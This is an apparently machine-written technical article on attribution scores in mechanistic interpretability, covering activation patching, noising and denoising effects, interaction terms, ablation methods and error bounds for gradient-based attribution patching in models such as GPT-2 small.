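# Attribution scores as approximations to intervention effects, and the axioms proposed for them

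## Components, interventions and attribution scores

An attribution score measures how much one part of a neural network, or one feature of its input, contributed to a particular output. Researchers use these scores to find the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. The most direct way to measure a part's contribution is to intervene, which means changing the part, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Large networks have too many parts to test each one this way, so many attribution scores are estimates or averages of intervention effects.

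### From a prompt to a single number

A neural network is a chain of computations, each of which takes numbers from earlier steps and passes its results to later ones. Most language models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in the order in which they run. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Attention heads add information from earlier positions in the text. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and contain neurons, each of which produces a single number. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the total at the final position into logits, which are scores for every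 token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A component is a part of the network whose output an experimenter can replace during a run, and its activation is the value it outputs on a given input. The experimenter can choose to treat a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a learned feature as a component. A learned feature is a pattern of activity that a second network has learned to pick out. The same head at two token positions usually counts as two components. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this work, a head outputs a list of 768 numbers at each position, while a neuron outputs a single number.

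A language model returns a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so its output also has to be reduced to a single number, called the metric. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, has an example where John hands Mary a bottle of milk and GPT-2 small has to predict the recipient's name. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John" (70.07% against 4.54%). Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged.

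### One patch, step by step

The milk sentence is an example of indirect object identification, a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. Each sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model must name the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

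To find the components responsible for a behaviour, an experimenter needs a clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted input, which matches it except in the detail under study. In an example from TransformerLens, the clean sentence is "After Martin and Amy went to the park, Amy gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Martin". The corrupted sentence makes Martin the giver, so the right answer is "Amy". The metric for both sentences is the logit of "Martin" minus the logit of "Amy". GPT-2 small scores 2.60 on the clean sentence and −5.77 on the corrupted one, a gap of 8.37.

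Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the metric, here −5.77.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but stop at one component, say a particular attention head at the last token, and overwrite its activation with the stored clean value. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered value, and read the metric.

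If the metric in the third run is still −5.77, restoring that head's clean activation made no difference. If it rises to 2.60, this one activation was enough to restore the clean result. A value of −1.58 would mean the patch closed half the gap between the corrupted and clean results. Zhang and Nanda divide the change in the metric by this gap, so that 0 stands for the corrupted result and 1 for the clean one. Researchers call this procedure denoising. Noising is the reverse, in which a corrupted activation is put into a clean run.

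Repeating the third run for each component in turn maps where the difference between the sentences affects the output. Part of the map is predictable, because the Martin and Amy sentences, each 15 tokens long including an opening marker, share their first ten tokens. Attention heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, so every activation at those ten positions is identical in the two runs and patching it has no effect. In *Attribution Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position for a similar pair of sentences about John, Mary and a bag. In the early layers, the effect appeared at the second mention of the giver. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the final token, where the model produces its answer, without appearing at any other position in between.

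Patching can only reveal how a model handles what differs between the two inputs. Both sentences about the drink are in English and both call for a name at the end. Components that process those shared features have similar activations in both runs, so patching them shows little, even if the model depends on them heavily. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the same prompt in Italian shows where the model stores the prompt's language. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components process the landmark and recall its location. A patching result is therefore specific to the pair of inputs used, or to the set of pairs over which the experimenter averaged.

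### The cost of patching everything

Each patch needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. It also has 3,072 neurons in each layer, so patching every neuron at every position of the same prompt takes 552,960 runs, which is tedious but possible with a small model.

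Intervening on each neuron separately is impractical in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, where a node is one neuron at one position. This matches the dimensions given in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla. The model has 80 layers with 32,768 neurons in each, and 80 × 32,768 × 1,024 is about 2.68 billion. With one forward pass per node and a thousand passes a second, testing every node would take 31 days for a single pair of prompts. Studying a behaviour in general requires averaging over many pairs, and the time grows in proportion.

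To reduce the number of runs, Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse components, such as the residual stream at a whole layer, and moving to finer ones afterwards. Nanda acknowledges that comparing a fast method with brute-force patching is somewhat unfair for this reason, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered. Even so, a search over individual neurons in a large model calls for a method that doesn't need a separate run for each neuron.

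### Gradients

The usual substitute is the gradient. For a function of one variable, the gradient is the slope at a point, which is the change in the output per unit change in the variable when that change is very small. For a function of many variables, the gradient is the list of slopes for each variable with the others held fixed.

A backward pass computes the slopes using the chain rule of calculus. If a variable affects the output through an intermediate result, its slope is the product of the slopes of the two steps. If it affects the output by several routes, the products for those routes are added together. The backward pass applies this rule from the output towards the input and reuses each result as it goes. A computer could also find the slopes by nudging each variable in turn and running the function again, but that would take as many extra runs as patching does.

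The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes three intermediate results, ln(x₁) = 0.693, x₁x₂ = 10 and sin(x₂) = −0.959, then combines them to get y = 11.652. The backward pass starts at y. A small rise in either of the first two results raises y by the same amount, so their slopes are 1. The third is subtracted, so its slope is −1. Since x₁ affects the logarithm with slope 1/2 and the product with slope 5, its total slope is 5.5. Likewise, the total slope for x₂ is 2 − cos(5), or about 1.72. A single backward pass therefore gives the slopes for both inputs and all three intermediate results.

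A network's activations are intermediate results in the computation of the metric, so one backward pass from the metric gives the gradient for every component at once. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to find gradients with respect to the model's parameters. For attribution, the experimenter keeps the gradients with respect to the activations.

The amount of computation the backward method needs hardly depends on the number of variables. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* puts a full gradient at less than 6 times the computation of evaluating the function once, and typically 2 to 3 times. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, often 4 to 5 times. In the survey's timings for a function of 50 variables, numerical nudging took 28.6 times as long as one evaluation, and the backward method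 took 1.96 times as long. The main drawback is memory use, because the computer must store the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

Nanda estimated how much attribution patching reduces compute for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates each effect as the gradient times the change in the activation, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a reduction of some 30,000 times. The estimates can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an activation, while a patch may replace that activation with a distant one.

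### Input features and internal components

Much of the theory of attribution was developed for inputs, to answer questions such as which pixels led a network to label a picture as a boat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution formally. Let F be a function that represents the network, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) an input and x′ a baseline, the reference for measuring contributions. An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). For a picture, the baseline might be an entirely black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every method that divides a prediction among features needs a baseline, whether or not its users state one. Common choices besides zero are the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the picture.

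The same definition applies to components. With the prompt fixed and the network cut at some layer, F is the computation from the cut to the metric, x is the clean activations at the cut, and the corrupted activations can serve as the baseline. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that research on input attribution and component attribution uses the same techniques and differs mainly in what it applies them to. They pair Shapley values for input features with Shapley values for neurons, and simple gradient scores for inputs with attribution patching.

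Changing one input pixel leaves the other pixels as they were, but changing an early attention head also changes the activations of later heads that depend on it. Nanda notes that the estimates for all the heads in layer 7 add up to the estimate for that attention layer, but that the estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added in the same way. A theorem about separate inputs therefore applies most directly to components at the same depth.

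### Two small functions

Real networks are too complicated to work through by hand, but two functions of two variables already show much of what can go wrong with attribution. Both use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The functions are

- OR: f(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
- AND: g(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1)

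x and y can represent the activations of two components in the same layer, and the function's value can represent the metric. The clean point is (1, 1) and the corrupted point is (0, 0). At the other two corners, one component has its clean value and the other has its corrupted value.

| x | y | OR: f(x, y) | AND: g(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

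At the corners of the square, f and g match the logical operations they are named after. Between the corners, f increases gradually with x + y until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant, while g stays at 0 until the sum reaches 1, then increases gradually. Subtracting both inputs and the output from 1 turns either function into the other, so g(x, y) = 1 − f(1 − x, 1 − y).

The OR function matches a small network that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to criticise earlier attribution methods. AND and OR both have counterparts in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda compare AND to an attention head that depends on an earlier one, and OR to a pair of heads either of which can do the job. Wang and colleagues found the OR pattern in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the heads that normally copied the right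 name, backup heads took over.

Three families of scores apply both to functions like these and to full networks. Gradient scores, such as attribution patching, multiply the slope at a single point by the change in the variable. Path methods, the best known being integrated gradients, add up the slopes along a route from the baseline to the actual value. Shapley values, from game theory, average the effect of switching a variable from its baseline to its actual value over every order in which the variables can be switched.

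## What an intervention effect measures

Researchers often describe an attribution score as an approximation to a component's true effect. Activation patching can run in either direction, so it gives at least two candidates for that effect. The noising effect is the metric on the clean run minus the metric when the network runs on the clean input with one component set to its corrupted value. The denoising effect is the metric when the network runs on the corrupted input with one component set to its clean value, minus the metric on the corrupted run. With these signs, a positive effect means the clean activation supports the behaviour. The two effects can differ completely for the same component and the same pair of inputs.

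### Redundancy and conjunction

The OR function f and the AND function g show how noising and denoising differ. In OR, noising x changes the output from f(1, 1) to f(0, 1). Both are 1, so the effect is 0. Denoising x changes the output from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 1, so the effect is 1. In AND, noising x changes the output from g(1, 1) = 1 to g(0, 1) = 0, so the effect is 1. Denoising x changes the output from g(0, 0) to g(1, 0). Both are 0, so the effect is 0. The results for y are the same.

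In OR, either variable at 1 is enough to make the output 1. Noising one variable at a time therefore shows no effect, even though corrupting both lowers the output from 1 to 0. AND outputs 1 only when both variables are 1, so denoising one at a time shows no effect for either, since the other is still corrupted.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's stored activation already reflects both words, but denoising the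 head does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. A successful denoising patch late in the network therefore doesn't show that earlier components are irrelevant.

Using both tests can reveal how components combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues used each test to search for important connections between components. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. They then checked the labels in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and for additive connections the damage grew with the number removed. The labels depend on where each search stops. If one search keeps many more connections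 than the other, additive connections are mislabelled, so Chen and colleagues kept the two sets equal in size.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small while checking for missing components. When they knocked out all three "name movers", the heads that normally copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the altered model and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct influence "backup name mover heads". They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

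Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

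Gong and colleagues also proved that no per-component score computed from the intact model alone can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the OR function, for example, when x is 1, f equals 1 for every y between 0 and 1, just as it would if y were not an input, so y's effect can be seen only by changing x. Real backups are usually less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original component still had a reduced but visible effect.

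### The same effects in mediation analysis

Statisticians met this problem earlier, in causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the clean input a is the treatment, the corrupted input a′ is the baseline, and the component M is the mediator. Y(a, M(a′)) stands for the metric when the model runs on a but M takes the value it has under a′. Three quantities follow:

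- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which is the noising effect
- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), which is the denoising effect
- interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Substituting the definitions gives NIE = PIE + INT. For x in the OR function, this is 0 = 1 + (−1), and the interaction is negative because the inputs are redundant. For x in the AND function, it is 1 = 0 + 1, and the interaction is positive because the output requires both inputs.

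Authors use different names for these effects. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its baseline, which is the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that calls the denoising effect "pure" and keeps "natural" for the noising effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses "pure" and "total" natural indirect effects for the two. The sign convention also varies. Kramár and colleagues subtract the clean metric from the patched one, the reverse of the order used here, and then take the absolute value, which discards the direction of the effect.

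### Interaction as curvature

In a transformer, the residual stream carries earlier results past each component to later layers. For an attention head, the outputs of the other heads in its layer also bypass it. Patching a component changes its contribution but not the results that bypass it, and later layers then process both together.

Let u be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and v the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

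INT = uᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the clean, corrupted, noised and denoised runs. Noising and denoising both move the stream by u, but noising does so with the bypass at its clean value and denoising with the bypass at its corrupted value. The interaction is the difference between the two results. It therefore measures how much the effect of moving along u changes as the stream also moves along v, which is a second derivative. If the metric were the product xy, for example, the mixed second derivative would be 1 everywhere, and a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would give a noising effect of 1, a denoising effect of 0 and an interaction of 1. The curvature formula requires a smooth function, so it doesn't apply at the kink in a ReLU, but the definition from the four runs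 still does.

The interaction is at most the length of u times the length of v times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. It is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if their effects add. Similar prompts should therefore give similar noising and denoising effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the attention heads by each effect and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones.

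| Task | Corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than (complete a range of years) | The starting year becomes 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
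| Indirect object identification | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year becomes 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

These figures come from exact patching, so they contain no approximation error. They also give reason for caution about test models with known circuits. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from programs, the interaction was zero for every component and input pair. An attribution method could do well on such models without being tested on nonzero interactions.

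### Individual heads

The difference is large for some of the most important heads in GPT-2 small. The averages below are in units of logit difference and come from 1,000 prompt pairs with three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
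| L9H6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | Steers copying away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. L9H6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, and its effect changes sign. The heads that detect the repeated name rank higher by noising than by denoising. In the corrupted sentence, no name repeats and the correct name is missing, so restoring a signal about repetition leaves the later heads with nothing useful to copy. In the clean sentence, the same signal contributes more than one logit.

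A negative interaction alone doesn't identify a backup. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, but three of them have about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Another backup, L11H2, switches from harming the right answer (−0.36) to supporting it (0.24). The single-component interaction combines a head's relations to everything else in the model, so finding which components it interacts with requires patching several at once.

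### Joint effects

Suppose an experimenter noises a whole set of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is

joint effect − noising effect of A − noising effect of B

In OR this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and in AND it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT, because a redundant component matters more once the other is removed. A set of 26 heads has 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets of two or more, so nobody can measure every term separately even for a circuit of this size.

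The interaction terms can be large enough that noising more heads has a smaller effect. Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while noising only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by 4.75. The drop was smaller with all heads noised on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads support the right answer while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is noised, noising them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the total for all 144 heads, up to rounding.

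This matters for faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, which measures how much of a behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. The damage in that test is the joint effect of all the replaced components, so it may be large even if each component's individual effect is small, because the individual effects leave out the interactions between components. Replacing even two components together can do more damage than the sum of their individual effects. In the greater-than task, replacing one early feed-forward block with its average output caused damage of 0.374 and replacing the next one caused 0.517, but replacing both caused 1.107.

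### Whether to remove the interaction

Ranking by the denoising effect removes the interaction and keeps a score that belongs to the component alone, but it misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine heads in the groups that detect repetition, while the top 26 by denoising include only one of them, L5H5. Using closer prompts shrinks the interaction but also loses heads that detect repetition. When the corruption only swaps the two names, the two rankings nearly agree, but all four of the circuit's induction heads, including L5H5, drop out of the top 26.

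Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction, an idea they take from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that statisticians too often treat interaction terms as a nuisance. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation subsides if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is entirely interaction. High radiation exposure, by contrast, can cause infertility through permanent damage to the gonads, so its effect is purely indirect. A doctor would want to know which case applies, since stopping the exposure helps only in the first.

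The case for reporting the interaction is persuasive for patching too. Measuring both effects takes two patched runs per component instead of one, and subtracting one effect from the other then gives the interaction without any more runs. The interaction is harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the values in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each group of heads does, and they warn that other circuits may not divide into such clear groups. Averages can also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs exceeded the absolute value of its mean.

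### What replaces the activation

Both effects described so far use a matched corrupted input. Researchers who want to remove a component rather than compare two inputs use ablation. They replace the activation with a value that contains no information about the current input, and the result depends on which value they choose.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of prompts.
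- Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, drawn at random. Some authors also use this name for patching from a matched corrupted prompt.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions on the task.

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which introduced that method, distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing a component's activation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the activation with zero risks spoofing because, as Wang and colleagues note, later components may rely on the average activation as a fixed offset, which zero removes along with the information.

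A random replacement that is independent of the input amounts to an average over constants, so it does at least as much damage as the best single constant. Optimal ablation uses that constant, and therefore gives the smallest effect of any method that deletes all the information about the input. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they measured damage as the loss relative to the intact model's own predictions. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation, so on this account most of the damage measured by the older methods was due to spoofing.

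A small effect under optimal ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant to the task as a whole, because a constant fitted to the task's own prompts can preserve what those prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about averages. Averaging over the task's prompts removes what varies between them but keeps what they share, such as the fact that one name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

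The choice of replacement doesn't always change which component ranks first. For factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first feed-forward block ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts, though the size of the effects varied. Li and Janson found more disagreement across components in general. The rank correlation with patching from a matched prompt was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

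### Which effect to compare an estimate with

The noising effect is the right standard for estimates of whether corrupting one component would disrupt a behaviour in an otherwise normal run, and the denoising effect is the right standard for estimates of which single component could restore it. An estimate of 0.3 for L9H9 would almost equal the noising effect but be less than an eighth of the denoising effect. Estimates of the effect of removing a group should be compared with the group's measured joint effect, for which the sum of individual scores is a poor substitute. Optimal ablation comes closest to measuring how much a task depends on the information in a component, subject to the limitation about shared information. Shapley values average a component's effect over many contexts, so they should be compared with that average.

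To find backups, an experimenter has to measure how a component's effect changes after the main components are removed. Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores separate the eight backup heads from the rest. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Exact single-head ablation in the intact model scored 0.603, and attribution patching, which only estimates an effect, scored 0.650. Comparing each head's exact effect before and after removing the name movers raised the score to 0.941. Using gradient-based estimates instead of exact effects in that comparison still gave 0.938, so in this test the choice of which effect to measure mattered far more than the precision of the estimate.

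## The gradient as a linear estimate, and the size of its error

Attribution patching predicts the effect of a patch by treating the network as a linear function of the activation. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt fixed and the later layers recomputed from a. If the activation changes by δ, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + terms of second and higher order

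where ∇M(a) is the gradient at the starting activation. The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in the matching number and adding up the products, 768 of them for a head in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching keeps the term ∇M(a)·δ and drops everything after it. The estimate is exact if M follows a straight line from a to a + δ.

### Which run supplies the gradient

Noising starts from the clean run and denoising starts from the corrupted run, so each effect has its own linear estimate:

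- noising effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient on the clean run
- denoising effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient on the corrupted run

Both formulas use the same change in the activation and differ only in the gradient. For the OR function f, the slope in x is 0 at the clean point (1, 1), so the estimated noising effect is 0. At the corrupted point (0, 0) the slope is 1, so the estimated denoising effect is 1. Both estimates are exact, but using the clean gradient to estimate the denoising effect would give 0 instead of 1. For AND, the slope is 1 at the clean point and 0 at the corrupted point, and both estimates are again exact.

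Nanda introduced attribution patching in 2023 and took the gradient on the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean run, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Kramár and colleagues trace the first-order expansion behind the method to papers from 2016 and 2017 on making networks smaller and faster by removing the parts that matter least.

Computing either estimate for all components at once takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Estimating both effects takes a second backward pass, because the two gradients come from different runs.

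### Small and large activations

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the first feed-forward block. Nanda attributes the poor residual stream estimates to layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each block. The effect of a change therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the total, while patching the whole stream replaces everything at once.

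Zhang and Wang (2026) later reported consistent results in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. In GPT-2 small, the median relative error was 5.1% for attention heads and 42.1% for the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, a research model with 410 million parameters, the figures were 4.1% and 45.4%.

A low median doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the components that matter most, and accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the estimates had the wrong sign for changes to the direction named in an instruction. Attribution patching gave these changes the largest positive effect of any type tested, but exact patching gave them a negative one.

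Nanda recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with exact patching. Kramár and colleagues use it this way, patching components in order of their estimated effect. The order matters more here than the size of each estimate, and they tested only the order. An experimenter who wants to report the estimates themselves needs to know how large the errors are.

### A worked example

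Suppose the metric is a function of a single activation, M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Let the corrupted activation be 0 and the clean activation be δ. At 0 the slope is 1 and the second derivative is −1, so the linear term is δ and the quadratic term is −δ²/2. The remainder is the actual change in the metric, 1 − e^(−δ), minus the sum of these two terms.

| δ | True effect | Linear term | Quadratic term | Linear + quadratic | Remainder |
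|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.200 | −0.020 | 0.180 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 3.000 | −4.500 | −1.500 | 2.450 |

For the smallest change, the linear estimate is about 10% too high, and the quadratic term removes nearly all of the error. At δ = 1, the quadratic term reduces the error from 0.368 to 0.132. At δ = 3, the quadratic term makes the estimate worse, moving it from 2.05 too high to 2.45 too low and giving it the wrong sign.

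With only one variable, noising and denoising have the same true effect, but their linear estimates still differ. At δ = 1 the true effect is 0.632, while the slope at the clean end gives an estimate of 0.368 and the slope at the corrupted end gives 1.

### The error formula

For a component with many numbers, Zhang and Wang write the error of the linear estimate as

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation, and Φ is the remainder. The interaction formula of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, uᵀHv, has a similar form but combines two different changes, one in the component and one in what bypasses it. Here the component's own change appears on both sides. A component can therefore have no interaction and still have a poor linear estimate, as in the example above.

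Limiting the remainder requires an assumption about smoothness. Zhang and Wang assume that second derivatives exist and are continuous along the straight line from a to a + δ, and that the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance from a. It follows that

|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. In the worked example L₃ is 1, so the limits are 0.0013, 0.167 and 4.5 for the three rows, and each remainder falls within its limit. Most modern language models meet the smoothness condition because they use softmax and smooth relatives of ReLU. ReLU itself fails it, since its slope jumps at zero.

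Nobody knows L₃ for a real network, so Zhang and Wang estimated it by probing the Hessian at three points along each line, which can only give a value at or below the true one. With these estimates, the bound held for 82% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The failures don't contradict the theorem, because an estimate of L₃ that is too low makes the bound too tight. The computed bound therefore indicates the likely size of the error but doesn't guarantee that the error stays within it.

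### A reliability score

The quadratic term is easier to interpret when compared with the estimate it would correct. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of a component as

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

so a high score means a less reliable estimate. Near 0, the quadratic term is negligible. Near 1, it is as large as the estimate and could double it or cancel it. Let α be the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the quadratic term. If α is below 1, the relative error |E|/|∇M·δ| lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R. In the worked example with δ = 1, R is 0.5 and α is 1/3, so the relative error must lie between 0.33 and 0.67. It is 0.37.

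Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. It caught 89% of the estimates with errors that large (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate (the precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had errors above 50%, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. The absence of a flag is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, but flagged estimates mainly need checking.

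The score depends on derivatives at the starting point. If the gradient and the curvature are both zero there, as they are in a flat region, the score gives no indication of a large effect further along the line.

### Where the curvature comes from

One might hope to predict the error from the component's own nonlinearity, which is cheap to compute. Let z be the number that enters a neuron, f the neuron's activation function and G everything after it, so that the metric is G(f(z)). By the chain rule, its second derivative with respect to z is

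G″(f(z))·f′(z)² + G′(f(z))·f″(z)

The first term comes from the curvature of later layers and the second from the curvature of the neuron itself. Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative with f″(z) in three model families. The full second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² gave errors above 750%, worse than those of the uncorrected estimates. Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the response of later layers.

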